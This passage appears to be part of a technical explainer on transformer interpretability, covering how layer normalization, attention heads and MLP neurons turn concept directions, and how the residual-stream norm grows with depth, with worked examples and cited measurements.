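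If the vector overlaps with the state, adding and subtracting it have unequal effects. For the state (10, 0) and the vector (5, 5), the first-order formula predicts a shift of about 29 degrees either way. Adding the vector actually gives (15, 5), which is 18 degrees from the original direction, and subtracting it gives (5, −5), which is 45 degrees from it. Subtraction also shortens the state, so the same sideways step turns it further. If the vector points in the same direction as the state, the formula predicts no effect. That is correct for any addition, but subtracting 1.5 times the state reverses the normalized copy.

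### How per-token scaling tilts a class difference

A concept vector is a difference between two groups of states, and the states can differ in length. For example, a positive state (3, 4) and a negative state (0, 4) differ by (3, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 4, so scaling both to length one gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). These differ by (0.6, −0.2), which is 18 degrees away from the original difference. The second coordinate was the same in both states, but the positive state is longer, so scaling shrinks its second coordinate more.

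In general, let $c$ now stand for the negative state, $c+v$ for the positive one, and $r_-$ and $r_+$ for their lengths. The scaled difference is

$$\frac{c+v}{r_+}-\frac{c}{r_-} = \frac{v}{r_+} - \left(\frac{1}{r_-}-\frac{1}{r_+}\right)c$$

so the tilt always goes along the shared content $c$, and it disappears when the two lengths are equal. The states (1.5, 4) and (−1.5, 4) also differ by (3, 0), but scaling doesn't tilt the difference at all. When the concept vector is at right angles to the negative state, as in the first example, the tilt is exactly half the angle between the two states. It is therefore small whenever the concept is a small part of the state. With (3, 40) and (0, 40) it is only 2 degrees.

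Scaling can also undo a tilt. Suppose the positive state is (3, 44) and the negative one is (0, 40), perhaps because the positive texts produce longer states. The raw difference is (3, 4), which is mostly extra length. After scaling, the difference is within 2 degrees of the first axis. A concept direction computed from the raw stream would then be 55 degrees away from the difference that the sublayer receives. Such a direction could be a poor guide to what later layers respond to, even without any drift between layers.

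Averaging over many texts adds another discrepancy, because normalizing each state before averaging gives states with small norms more weight than averaging the raw states does. Normalizing the two class means therefore doesn't give the average class difference that the sublayer receives.

A neuron that reads the normalized copy can write the tilt into the residual stream. In the first example, add a third coordinate that is zero in both states, and suppose that a neuron reads the second coordinate of the unit-length copy and writes 2.5 times its value to the third. It writes 2 on the positive text and 2.5 on the negative one. The concept doesn't affect the second coordinate in the stream, but it does affect what the neuron writes, so the concept vector becomes (3, 0, −0.5), a turn of about 9 degrees.

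### Where the normalization sits

Whether the tilt reaches the stream directly depends on where the model normalizes. With $F$ for a sublayer and $w$ for its raw output:

| Placement | Update of the stream | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sublayer (pre-norm) | $x' = x + F(\mathrm{norm}(x))$ | most current models |
| After the addition (post-norm) | $x' = \mathrm{norm}(x + F(x))$ | original transformer, BERT |
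| On the write, before the addition | $x' = x + \mathrm{norm}(w)$ | MLP writes in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 |

In a post-norm model, the tilt from normalization stays in the stream. Even if the sublayer outputs in the example are negligible and don't depend on the concept, the direction of the concept vector changes from (3, 0) to (0.6, −0.2), a turn of 18 degrees. In a pre-norm stream, the concept direction cannot turn without a concept-dependent write. The gain also multiplies the stream's coordinates, so unequal gains turn the concept direction again at each normalization. The recurrence for the concept vector no longer holds, because every step rescales each token's old state by a different amount.

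Post-norm also shrinks old content directly. Xiong and colleagues calculated the expected squared length of the state in networks with random weights, under simplifying assumptions such as uniform attention. In the post-norm network, each MLP's output raises the squared length by half before normalization brings it back. An old vector loses about 18% of its length at every MLP, so less than 9% remains after twelve layers, even without counting the attention sublayers. In the pre-norm network, the old vector keeps its length, but the squared length of the state grows to between 7 and 19 times its initial value over twelve layers. The vector's length relative to the state therefore falls to between 23% and 38% of what it was. Training changes these numbers, but post-norm dilutes old vectors much faster at initialization.

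*Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (Patil, Dennis and colleagues, 2026) describes the third placement in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, two families of open models that apply an extra RMSNorm to the MLP's output before adding it. The old state enters the sum unchanged, as in pre-norm, but the MLP no longer controls the length of its write. If every coordinate has the same gain $g$, every MLP write has length $g\sqrt D$ on every token.

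If an MLP's raw output is (0, 8) on texts with the concept and (0, 2) on texts without it, the two normalized writes are identical and contribute nothing to the concept vector. If the raw outputs are instead (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), they become full-length writes at right angles to each other. The concept-dependent part of the write can therefore come only from differences in the raw output's direction, and normalization can enlarge a tiny difference. Patil and colleagues ran into this sensitivity while designing a low-compute training method. The size of the MLP output varied so much on unusual tokens that the scale factor in the Jacobian could become very large, so they had to set a minimum value for the RMS.

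The size of a layer's write is fixed only while the gains are fixed, and training can raise them. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) argue in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that this is a clumsy way for a late layer to have more influence, because larger gains lengthen its write on every token and so make the stream grow faster.

### Why a layer has trouble deleting old content

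A pre-norm layer that uses fixed weights to subtract an old vector removes too much from short states and too little from long ones, as in the earlier example with states of length 80 and 125. Figliolia and Millidge note more generally that a layer can match the size of its writes to the length of the stream only on average across tokens. A small error in size hardly matters when a write adds something, but in a deletion it leaves a remnant of the old vector in the stream.

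The size of the remnant depends on how much the states vary in length. If the layer's weights delete the whole vector from states of length $L_0$, they leave a fraction $1 - L_0/L$ of it in a state of length $L$. If all tokens had lengths within 2% of $L_0$ at that layer, the layer could delete about 98% of the vector or more, so deletion is feasible wherever the length is predictable.

The scale can be predictable even if it varies. Suppose every state contained a component of length 50 in some fixed direction. That component would be half the length of the normalized copy when the state has length 100 and 40% when it has length 125, so the copy would still contain information about the scale. To recover the old vector's true length, a layer would have to divide one component of the copy by another, which an MLP can only approximate.

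How precisely a layer needs to recover the scale also depends on what it has to delete. If a vector marks something that is either present or absent, such as whether a token is inside a quotation, and always has the same length when present, the layer only has to detect it and add a fixed vector that cancels it. Two ReLU neurons can do this by producing an output that is zero below one threshold and constant above another, so uncertainty about the scale causes errors only near the thresholds. This doesn't work for a graded quantity, such as how positive a review is, because the length of its vector varies.

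Changing the architecture can remove this obstacle. Figliolia and Millidge consider multiplying each write by the current scale, $x' = x + \rho\,F(x/\rho)$ with $\rho = \mathrm{RMS}(x)$. A sublayer that subtracts a component from its normalized input would then remove exactly that component from the stream, whatever the state's length. They abandoned this rule because writes tend to point in the same direction as the state early in training, so the stream's length grew multiplicatively across layers and made training unstable.

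Gemma 3 normalizes the writes, so they have nearly the same length on every token. This should make the state's length more predictable, but it makes deleting a vector harder. To delete a vector of length 3 with a write whose length is always 10, the MLP has to give the write a component of exactly 3 against the old vector and put the rest in other directions.

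## How attention and MLP writes turn a direction

In a pre-norm model, a write turns a concept direction only if it depends on the concept. To compute such a write, attention can use content from any earlier position in the text, while an MLP can use only the state at its own position.

### Attention brings content in at an angle

Ferrando and colleagues write the output of one attention head at position $i$ as a weighted sum. With $z_j$ for the normalized copy of the state at position $j$,

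$$w_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, M z_j$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive, add up to one and depend on the text. The matrix $M$ is the product of the head's value and output matrices. It is fixed after training and transforms content from every position in the same way.

Take a matched pair of texts, one with the concept (+) and one without (−). Position $j$ contributes the following difference to the write:

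$$\alpha^+ M z^+ - \alpha^- M z^- = \alpha^+ M\,(z^+ - z^-) + (\alpha^+ - \alpha^-)\, M z^-$$

The term with $z^+ - z^-$ is the concept, moved from position $j$ and transformed by $M$. The term with $\alpha^+ - \alpha^-$ arises when the concept changes where the head attends. If the head puts a weight of 0.4 on a comma in one text and 0.1 in the other, the comma adds to the concept-dependent write even though its state is the same in both texts.

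Now suppose that a head puts half its weight on a token that bears the concept, that $M$ maps the unit concept vector to a vector of length 0.6 at 80 degrees to it, and that nothing else in the sum depends on the concept. The head then adds a concept-dependent write of length 0.3. If the receiving position already holds the concept as a unit vector, its concept vector goes from (1, 0) to

$$(1 + 0.3\cos 80^\circ,\; 0.3 \sin 80^\circ) \approx (1.05,\; 0.30)$$

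which is a turn of about 16 degrees. In the recurrence for the concept vector, this is $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.30$.

The size of the turn depends heavily on how much of the concept the receiving position already held. If the concept vector there had length 0.3, the same write would turn it by 40 degrees. If the position held none of the concept, its new concept direction would be the imported one, 80 degrees from the direction at the source. This matters for concept vectors taken at the last token, because much of what a model represents there has to come from earlier tokens.

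An angle as large as 80 degrees is plausible because heads are narrow. A head of width 64 in a stream with 768 coordinates can read only the part of a vector that lies in a 64-dimensional subspace. For a direction unrelated to that subspace, this part has about 29% of the vector's length. Even if the head copied that part unchanged, its output would be about 73 degrees from the original vector.

The change of direction may also be useful because it keeps information about different tokens separate. Elhage and colleagues believe that the stream often has subspaces dedicated to other tokens. If "the previous word is a name" arrived in the same direction as "this word is a name", later layers could not distinguish them. Still, some heads do little more than copy. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) examined a one-layer model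 with two heads. One head amplifies content without rotating or inverting it, while the other head's matrix keeps some directions and both rotates and reverses others.

### Averaging, and what the skip connection protects

An attention head's weights add up to one, so the head averages over positions, which shrinks whatever differs between them. The mean of 25 unrelated unit vectors has a length of about one fifth. A component that all 25 tokens share keeps its full length, while a concept present at only one of them shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its length. A head that spreads its weight evenly therefore transmits the language or topic of a text much better than the grammatical role of a single word.

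Oskin argues that models keep the content attention mixes nearly at right angles to the directions the read-out uses, because the same averaging would blur next-token predictions if attention mixed them. An intervention on small models supports this.

Two positions with the same attention weights receive the same write. If their states are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a head that weights them equally computes an average of zero, which doesn't distinguish them. The skip connection preserves their full difference in the residual stream because each position adds the average to its own state.

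The skip connection also limits how far a single write can turn a concept vector. If the concept-dependent write is $r$ times as long as the concept vector, with $r < 1$, it can turn the vector by at most $\arcsin r$. For $r = 0.3$, the limit is 17.5 degrees, so the head in the example comes close to it.

Attention mixing also spreads content to other positions. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), vectors added to the stream at an early layer changed the states at positions where they had not been added, while later writes obscured the original vectors.

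### Neurons that read one direction and write another

With $f_h$ for a neuron's activity and $o_h$ for its output weight vector, the MLP's concept-dependent write is

$$\sum_h \bigl(\bar f_h^{+} - \bar f_h^{-}\bigr)\, o_h$$

where the bars denote averages over the texts with and without the concept. A neuron's input weights affect this sum only through its activity. If a neuron responds to the concept and the resulting write has length 0.3 and lies at 80 degrees to the concept vector, the concept direction turns by 16 degrees, just as with the attention head.

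Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared neurons' input and output weights in 12 models. A gated neuron has two input vectors and multiplies the values it computes from them. They counted a neuron as writing along what it reads if its output vector had a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 with at least one input vector. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of all neurons met this criterion, as did up to half of those in layers 7 to 11. The other neurons write mostly perpendicular to each input vector.

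Even neurons that reinforce their input, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment neurons, hardly ever write exactly the direction they read. A cosine of 0.8 between the two directions means they are 37 degrees apart. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that these neurons add related information, for example by reading *Ireland* and writing *Dublin*. If so, enriching a concept also turns its direction. They have not yet tested this hypothesis by removing the neurons.

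### Writes that erase

Some components write in the opposite direction to what they read. Elhage and colleagues suggested that models do this to free space in a crowded stream, and called it memory management. As evidence from the weights, they cited neurons with opposed input and output vectors, and heads that attend mainly to their own token and whose $M$ has large negative eigenvalues. Such an $M$ reverses some directions, so the head subtracts part of what it reads at its own position. They added that a head may do this only in some contexts, which would be a different function from clearing space in general.

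Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, demonstrated erasure by intervention in a four-layer model. They tracked the fraction of one first-layer head's output that remained in the stream. It stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention sublayer, where it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there wrote against the first-layer head's output. When they removed that output from the values these six heads read, the fraction stayed at 0.91, so the heads were responding to the output and cancelling it.

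The six heads removed a median of 91% of the old output, but they removed less than 70% in a quarter of cases and more than 113% in another quarter. Fixed weights acting on normalized copies would produce this kind of imprecise cancellation, although varying attention weights could too.

The erased output may have had little to do with any concept. When Janiak and colleagues fed the first-layer head unrelated text, its apparent contribution to the scores of four chosen tokens stayed the same. Erasing content that is the same on all texts does not change the concept direction.

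In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) found that MLP neurons typically write against the direction that activates them. They trained models of 29 to 405 million parameters and computed, for each neuron, the average direction of change in the state that raises its activity. In the largest models, about five in six neurons had an output vector more than 90 degrees from that direction, compared with half at initialization. When the researchers reassigned the output vectors to other neurons partway through training, the vectors changed to fit their new neurons.

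Gerstner and Schütze found that enrichment dominates in the early-middle layers of their 12 models, while erasing neurons are more common near the end. Part of the disagreement may come from the gate. A slightly negative gate value flips the sign of the neuron's output, so a neuron whose weights appear to reinforce a direction will weakly erase it. Oh and colleagues warn that for gated neurons, the sign read from the weights can differ from the sign of the response.

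It is well established that trained models contain many neurons whose output opposes the direction they read. Attention heads are known to cancel earlier output in only one case, a single head in one small model. It remains a conjecture that either neurons or heads do this to free space.

A write exactly opposite to the concept vector shortens it without turning it, but erasing only some of its coordinates turns it. If the vector is (1, 1) and a neuron sets the first coordinate to zero, the result is (0, 1), which is 45 degrees from the original direction.

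### The linear response

Following single neurons doesn't show whether a layer turns all concepts together or each one separately. For this, Oskin approximates the layer by a matrix $A$, the linear response, chosen to predict the layer's write from the state as well as any matrix can:

$$w \approx A h + \text{constant}$$

If two states differ by a small vector $\delta$, their writes differ by about $A\delta$. The skip connection carries $\delta$ forward, so after the layer the states differ by about $(I + A)\,\delta$. A concept vector is a difference between mean states, so $v_\ell \approx (I + A)\, v_{\ell-1}$.

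$A$ predicts the write at a position from the state at the same position, so it captures content that attention imports from other positions only as far as the local state predicts that content. If attention brings in a concept that has no trace in the local state, $A$ doesn't capture it.

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S = (A + A^\top)/2$, which equals its own transpose, and an antisymmetric part $K = (A - A^\top)/2$, which equals minus its transpose. Two small examples show what each part does:

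$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Vector | Turn under $I+K$ | Length factor | Turn under $I+S$ | Length factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +16.7° | 1.04 | 0° | 1.30 |
| (1, 1) | +16.7° | 1.04 | −16.7° | 1.04 |
| (0, 1) | +16.7° | 1.04 | 0° | 0.70 |
| (−1, 1) | +16.7° | 1.04 | +16.7° | 1.04 |

The antisymmetric matrix turns every vector by the same angle. Its write is at right angles to the vector, so it also lengthens the vector slightly. The symmetric matrix stretches one axis and shrinks the other. Vectors on the axes keep their direction. Vectors between them turn toward the stretched axis, some clockwise and some counterclockwise, and these turns cancel over the whole set of vectors.

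For the vector (1, 1), both matrices give a cosine of 0.958 between the layers. We therefore can't tell from a single concept's cosine whether a layer rotates the whole space or only stretches it, and need either many concepts or the matrix itself.

The polar decomposition separates the two effects. It writes $I + A = RP$, where $P$ stretches or shrinks along perpendicular axes and $R$ is the rotation left over. For a symmetric $A$ whose eigenvalues are all above −1, $R$ is the identity, so there is no net rotation. (Below −1, the layer reverses a component instead of shrinking it.) In two dimensions, as long as $I + A$ does not flip the plane over, the angle of $R$ follows from

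$$\tan\theta = \frac{t}{1+s}$$

where $t$ is the lower-left entry of $K$ and $s$ is the average of the two diagonal entries of $A$. With $t = 0.3$, the rotation is 17 degrees if $s = 0$, and 31 degrees if $s = -0.5$. A layer that shrinks most of what it receives, as a layer full of erasing neurons does, therefore rotates more for the same antisymmetric part.

A single neuron that reads one direction and writes another contributes to both $S$ and $K$. For example, a neuron that reads the first coordinate and writes 0.3 times its value to the second turns (1, 0) by 17 degrees and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, for a net rotation of 8.5 degrees. In general, if $\varphi$ is the angle between the directions the neuron reads and writes, a formula from Oh and colleagues implies that the antisymmetric part holds a share $(1 - \cos^2\varphi)/2$ of the sum of the squared entries of the neuron's matrix. This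 share is 48% at 80 degrees and zero when the neuron only reinforces or erases the direction it reads.

### Why training leaves the response asymmetric

If $A$ were symmetric, a layer that wrote *Dublin* in response to *Ireland* would also have to write *Ireland* in response to *Dublin*, equally strongly. The training loss doesn't require this. The architecture doesn't either, because the matrices that read from the stream and the matrices that write to it are separate parameters, and their product need not be symmetric.

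*The Geometry of Semantic Space* (2026) set the MLP's output matrix to the transpose of its input matrix in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, which made the MLP's Jacobian exactly symmetric. Its eigenvalues were then all real, whereas the ordinary MLP's Jacobian has many complex ones. Each pair of complex eigenvalues corresponds to a plane in which the Jacobian turns vectors as well as stretching them.

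Even tied weights would not guarantee a symmetric $A$. Oskin points out that the best linear prediction of a write equals the layer's average Jacobian if the states follow a Gaussian distribution, and that real states don't. Suppose the state is (−1, −1), (0, 2) or (1, −1) with equal probability, and a ReLU neuron reads the first coordinate and writes along it. Ignoring normalization, its writes are 0, 0 and 1. With $x$ and $y$ for the two coordinates, the formula $\tfrac13 + \tfrac12 x - \tfrac16 y$ predicts all three exactly, so

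$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The neuron never reads the second coordinate, but that coordinate helps predict when the neuron is active. This makes $A$ asymmetric, with a net rotation of about 4 degrees, even though the neuron reads and writes the same direction.

Training favours some symmetry in MLPs. Oh and colleagues shuffled which input vector was paired with which output vector in a trained MLP, and the Jacobian was more symmetric with the trained pairing than with any of 999 shuffled ones. Only about a third of the symmetry in the middle layers came from single neurons opposing their own input. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes. The test only compares the Jacobian with chance, so an MLP can pass it even if its Jacobian has a large antisymmetric part.

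The skip connection can make a layer look more symmetric than its own computation is, because it adds the identity matrix, which is symmetric. If $A$, the Jacobian of the layer's own computation, is small, then $I + A$ is close to symmetric even if $A$ is not. For this reason, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) analyses each layer's Jacobian both with and without the identity, and the results differ for the late layers.

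## How fast the residual stream grows, and why

How strongly a real model dilutes old content depends on its growth rate, which is the norm of the state after a layer divided by the norm before it. The usual reference is still a 2023 post by Heimersheim and Turner, which reports a growth rate of about 1.045 per layer for GPT-2 XL. The post is now partly out of date because its models were early open ones with LayerNorm. Later measurements confirm that the stream grows in many kinds of model, but the rate varies widely, and some of the reasons Heimersheim and Turner gave for the growth now look weaker.

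### The 2023 measurements

Heimersheim had noticed the growth in GPT-2 small, and Turner had independently noticed it in GPT-2 XL. For their joint study, they asked GPT-4 for dozens of strings that could plausibly have come from GPT-2's training data and added a few of their own. They then recorded the norm of the residual stream at every layer and every position except the first. On a logarithmic scale, the norm in GPT-2 XL rises in nearly a straight line from layer 5 to layer 41.

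They repeated the measurement on other open models, including Meta's OPT and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and Pythia, and found long stretches of exponential growth in most of them. In the smallest GPT-2 models, growth was faster than exponential because the growth rate itself rose with depth. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the state's coordinates, which is proportional to the norm, rose from about 2 at the first layer to nearly 16 at the last, an average increase by a factor of about 1.2 per layer.

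In some of the EleutherAI models, the norm fell in the late layers. This surprised Heimersheim and Turner, who expected it to be hard for a model to cancel what is already in the residual stream. They suggested that these models might predict the norm well enough to cancel part of the stream anyway. A reader commented that the norm falls only in the last two layers and suspected that the read-out was the cause, since these models use a different tokenizer. Neither explanation has much evidence.

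The first token was the other exception. GPT-2 XL received an end-of-text marker at the start of each prompt, and the norm at that position rose sharply in the early layers, stayed high, and shrank after about layer 35. Because this token is always the same and attends only to itself, its state at each layer is the same on every prompt. Heimersheim and Turner reasoned that a model can cancel content precisely at this position because the norm there never varies.

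The first token also has an unusually large norm in newer models. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) ran eight prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and found a first-token norm of 20 at layer 0, 594 at layer 5, 595 at layer 20 and 248 at layer 27, identical across prompts. In the middle layers this is about 14 times the norm at later positions. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports a peak of 310 times the typical norm in Llama-3.1-8B and 11 times in Gemma-3-12B. In a text of 100 tokens, a single token with 310 times the typical norm raises the average norm fourfold, so an average that includes the first token can reflect that token more than the rest of the text.

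### Larger weights, or information that gets past LayerNorm

Each sublayer reads a copy of the residual stream rescaled to a fixed length, so its output doesn't get longer just because the stream has. Heimersheim and Turner considered two ways later sublayers could still produce longer outputs than earlier ones.

The simpler explanation for longer writes in later layers is that the weights or the normalization gains are larger there. The alternative is that normalization preserves some property of the state that affects the length of the write. For example, suppose that two normalized states have the same length, but one contains a single feature and the other contains two. Suppose also that the MLP has one neuron per feature, that each neuron writes a unit vector when its feature is present, and that the two vectors are at right angles. The write is then about 1.4 times as long for the second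 state. In this case, a stream that accumulates features would produce longer and longer writes even if the weights stayed the same size.

To test this for attention in GPT-2 XL, they computed the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of each head's value-output matrix, the matrix $M$ that transforms what the head moves. This norm gives the typical length of the matrix's output on a random normalized input. It rose with depth at about the same rate as the real attention writes, which supports the first explanation. But when they passed a random vector through all 25 heads' matrices and summed the outputs, the result was about five times as long as a real attention write. They suggested that the heads may put much of their weight on the first token, whose transformed content could be short, or that a random vector may be a poor substitute for a real state, or both.

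For the MLPs, they fed random normalized vectors to every layer. Because these inputs don't depend on the layer, any growth in the outputs with depth must come from the weights. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as the real MLP writes. But they were again much longer than the real writes, and about four times as many neurons were active as on real states. None of the MLP's weight matrices individually grew by 4.5% per layer. The fraction of active neurons did grow at that rate, but only from layer 5 to about layer 20.

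These tests support the first explanation but don't rule out the second. The MLPs responded far more strongly to random vectors than to real states of the same normalized length, so the length of a write depends on what kind of vector the layer receives. Heimersheim and Turner wondered whether random vectors contain "more features".

### Why training would produce growth

Heimersheim and Turner favour the explanation that training produces larger weights in late layers because overshadowing old content is easier than cancelling it. They first saw support for this in weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training. If the weights grow exponentially with depth despite the penalty, the growth must help the model. They later added that training often exempts the normalization gains from weight decay. Raising the gains can then make the late layers' writes larger without incurring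 the penalty, so the growth is weaker evidence that the model needs larger writes.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) also suggests that the gains may drive the growth, but its explanation doesn't involve cancellation. To overwrite the state, a layer must write a vector about as long as the state. The state gets longer with depth even when the writes are independent, so each layer needs a longer vector than the one before to overwrite it, even if it could cancel old content perfectly.

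*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a study of single coordinates with extremely large values, describes a large residual stream as also doing little harm in the forward pass of a pre-norm model, since every block normalizes what it reads. Some of the growth may therefore serve no purpose, although a longer state does weaken the gradient that reaches the earlier layers during training. Figliolia and Millidge point out that writes align with the state early in training, which can already make the norm grow about linearly with depth before the layers have learned much.

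Cancelling is hard only where the state's norm is hard to predict. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) examined seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on 40 prompts each, and found that the norms cluster tightly around a typical value. Many MLP neurons also write against the direction they read. Both findings make the difficulty of cancelling a weaker explanation for the growth than it seemed in 2023, although overshadowing could still be useful to a model.

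### Growth in later models

Researchers have since measured growth in other model families, though over different ranges of layers. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), which examines how models represent arithmetic, sampled five layers in each of three models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth over the layers it analysed in three other models. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured the residual stream of Gemma 2 27B, a Google model that normalizes its writes before adding them to the stream.

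| Model | Layers | Total growth | Rate per layer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 5 to 41 | 4.9 | 1.045 | Heimersheim and Turner |
| GPT-2 small | analysed range | 4.3 | 1.111 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Gemma-2-2B | analysed range | 1.5 | 1.077 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| Qwen3-8B | analysed range | 4.4 | 1.326 | *Intrinsic Structure* |
| GPT-J | five sampled | 3.1 | | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
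| Pythia | five sampled | 3.7 | | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Llama | five sampled | 8.8 | | *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 to 31 | 21 | 1.10 | Hollowell |

The per-layer growth rates from *Intrinsic Structure* are rough. Even over all twelve layers of GPT-2 small, a rate of 1.111 compounds to only 3.5, less than the reported total of 4.3. A rate of 1.326 reaches 4.4 in little more than five layers, so it can't hold across most of Qwen's layers.

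The growth of the norm is comparable between models, but its absolute size is not. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* reports norms in GPT-J and Pythia that were 5 to 20 times those in Llama at each sampled layer. That gap is weak evidence of a difference in how the models work, because multiplying the embedding and every write to the residual stream by the same number leaves the normalized copies that the layers read, and therefore the output, practically unchanged.

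Normalizing what each sublayer writes to the residual stream doesn't prevent growth. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found a mean norm of about 940 at layer 0, 3,300 at layer 12 and 19,400 at layer 31. If a vector stays in the stream unchanged from layer 12 to layer 31, its size relative to the stream therefore falls to 17% of what it was. Over 19 layers of GPT-2 XL, it would fall to 43%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that a stream that sums its writes grows with depth even if the model normalizes both the inputs and the outputs of its sublayers. The Beam model rescales the stream itself to avoid this.

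The gains set the length of each normalized write, and Liu, Costello and Costello (2025) report in a company blog post that Gemma's gains reach about 300 in later layers. If the gain were 300 on all 4,608 coordinates of Gemma 2 27B, one write would have a length of about 20,000, roughly that of the whole residual stream at layer 31. When Gahtan and colleagues removed the output normalization from trained Gemma 3 models, the stream collapsed, as expected if the gains supply most of its length.

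### How long each write is, and where it points

Norms of whole states don't show what each layer contributes. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured each layer's write in Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems. They computed the write's length relative to the state and its cosine with the state.

Before training, every sublayer's write has the same expected length, so later writes stay as long relative to the growing residual stream only if training enlarges them. In Llama 3.1 70B, training seems to enlarge them enough only in the first half of the network, where their relative length stays fairly steady. It then drops sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rises again only in the last few layers.

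The cosine between each layer's write and the current state changes at the same depth. The first layer's write is nearly perpendicular to the state, and the next few layers' writes point partly along it. Through the rest of the first half, the writes tend to point partly against the state, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing features. From the middle onward the cosines are positive, which they interpret as strengthening existing features. They caution that a layer that erases one feature and writes a new one would not stand out in this measure.

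Together, the two quantities determine the growth rate. If the write is $r$ times as long as the state and has a cosine of $c$ with it, then

$$g = \sqrt{1 + 2rc + r^2}$$

In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where $r$ is small, the state can't grow much at any one layer, and an old vector's share of the state shrinks slowly until the last few layers. In the first half, $r$ is larger and dilution can be fast, but the negative cosines slow it down. For a write 30% as long as the state, the growth rate is 1.044 if $c=0$ and 1.015 if $c=-0.1$.

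The negative cosines also mean that layers remove some old content from the stream, though that content may not be about concepts. Csordás and colleagues found that the states at neighbouring layers nearly all have a cosine close to 1, and attribute this to a known tendency of transformer states to point in similar directions. A write that points against the state could therefore mostly shrink a component that all texts share, which would leave a concept vector unchanged and even slow its dilution.

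The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 have the same drop in the middle. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 models, the late writes stay larger relative to the stream, especially in the 14-billion-parameter version. In the 32-billion-parameter version, early layers contribute less than late ones, so late dilution should be stronger there than in Llama.

Weight decay might explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues infer from published weights that Llama's developers applied weight decay to the gains, which pulls them towards zero. Qwen's gains grow slowly with depth, as if they were exempt. Decayed gains would make it harder for Llama's late layers to write long vectors. This explanation is a guess based on two model families, and a penalty that applies to every layer doesn't obviously produce a sudden drop in the middle of the network.

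### The same growth from very different layers

Three made-up layers with the same growth rate show how little a norm curve reveals about direction:

| Write length relative to the state | Cosine of the write with the state | Growth rate | Turn of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 5° |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.044 | 17° |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 1.044 | 28° |

A model could move from the last row to the first halfway through the network, as Llama 3.1 70B seems to, and its norm would still rise in a straight line on a logarithmic plot. All three layers dilute an old vector equally if they neither cancel nor reinforce it. If they cancel part of the vector, its share of the stream falls faster than it would from norm growth alone, and if they reinforce it, the share falls more slowly.

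Write lengths alone don't fully explain how similar the states at different layers are, either. Gahtan and colleagues calculated how similar those states would be in 16 models if each model's writes kept their measured lengths but were unrelated to one another. The real states were more similar in every model, largely because the writes of different layers point in related directions.

How far the state turns also doesn't determine how far a concept direction turns. That depends on how the layer's writes differ between texts with and without the concept. A layer like the one in the middle row could leave a short concept vector's direction unchanged or turn it by 45 degrees, with a growth rate of 1.044 in either case.

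## How similar states, learned features and concept vectors are from layer to layer

Whole states change little from one layer to the next. But many learned features, the recurring components that a separate network learns to find in the states, have no close counterpart one layer later, and concept directions can lose most of their alignment within eight layers. These results look contradictory, and differences between models can't fully explain why, because one 12-layer model, Pythia-160M, appears in studies of all three.

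### Whole states

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through transformers of several sizes and measured the cosine similarity between each token's states before and after a layer. Neighbouring states were fairly similar, and more so in larger models. Depth may account for some of this trend, since Pythia-70M has 6 layers and Pythia-1.4B has 24, so each layer is a smaller fraction of the larger model.

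Before taking the cosines, they subtracted from each state the average state at that layer, because the norm grows with depth. Growth in norm alone doesn't change a cosine, but the subtraction still matters because it removes the component that all tokens share, which can hide almost any change in the rest. Suppose a token's state goes from (20, 1, 0) to (30, 0, 1), while the average state goes from (20, 0, 0) to (30, 0, 0). The cosine between the token's two states is 0.998. After subtraction the states are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine is zero, because everything that distinguished this token from the average has changed.

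The raw cosines near 1 that Csordás and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 70B are hard to interpret, because a mean shared by all tokens can raise them. In the models that Lawson and colleagues measured, neighbouring states were similar even after the mean was subtracted, so the similarity extends to what distinguishes one token from another.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, or feature, has a fixed direction and an activity, which measures how much of the feature a given state contains. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as words about panic.

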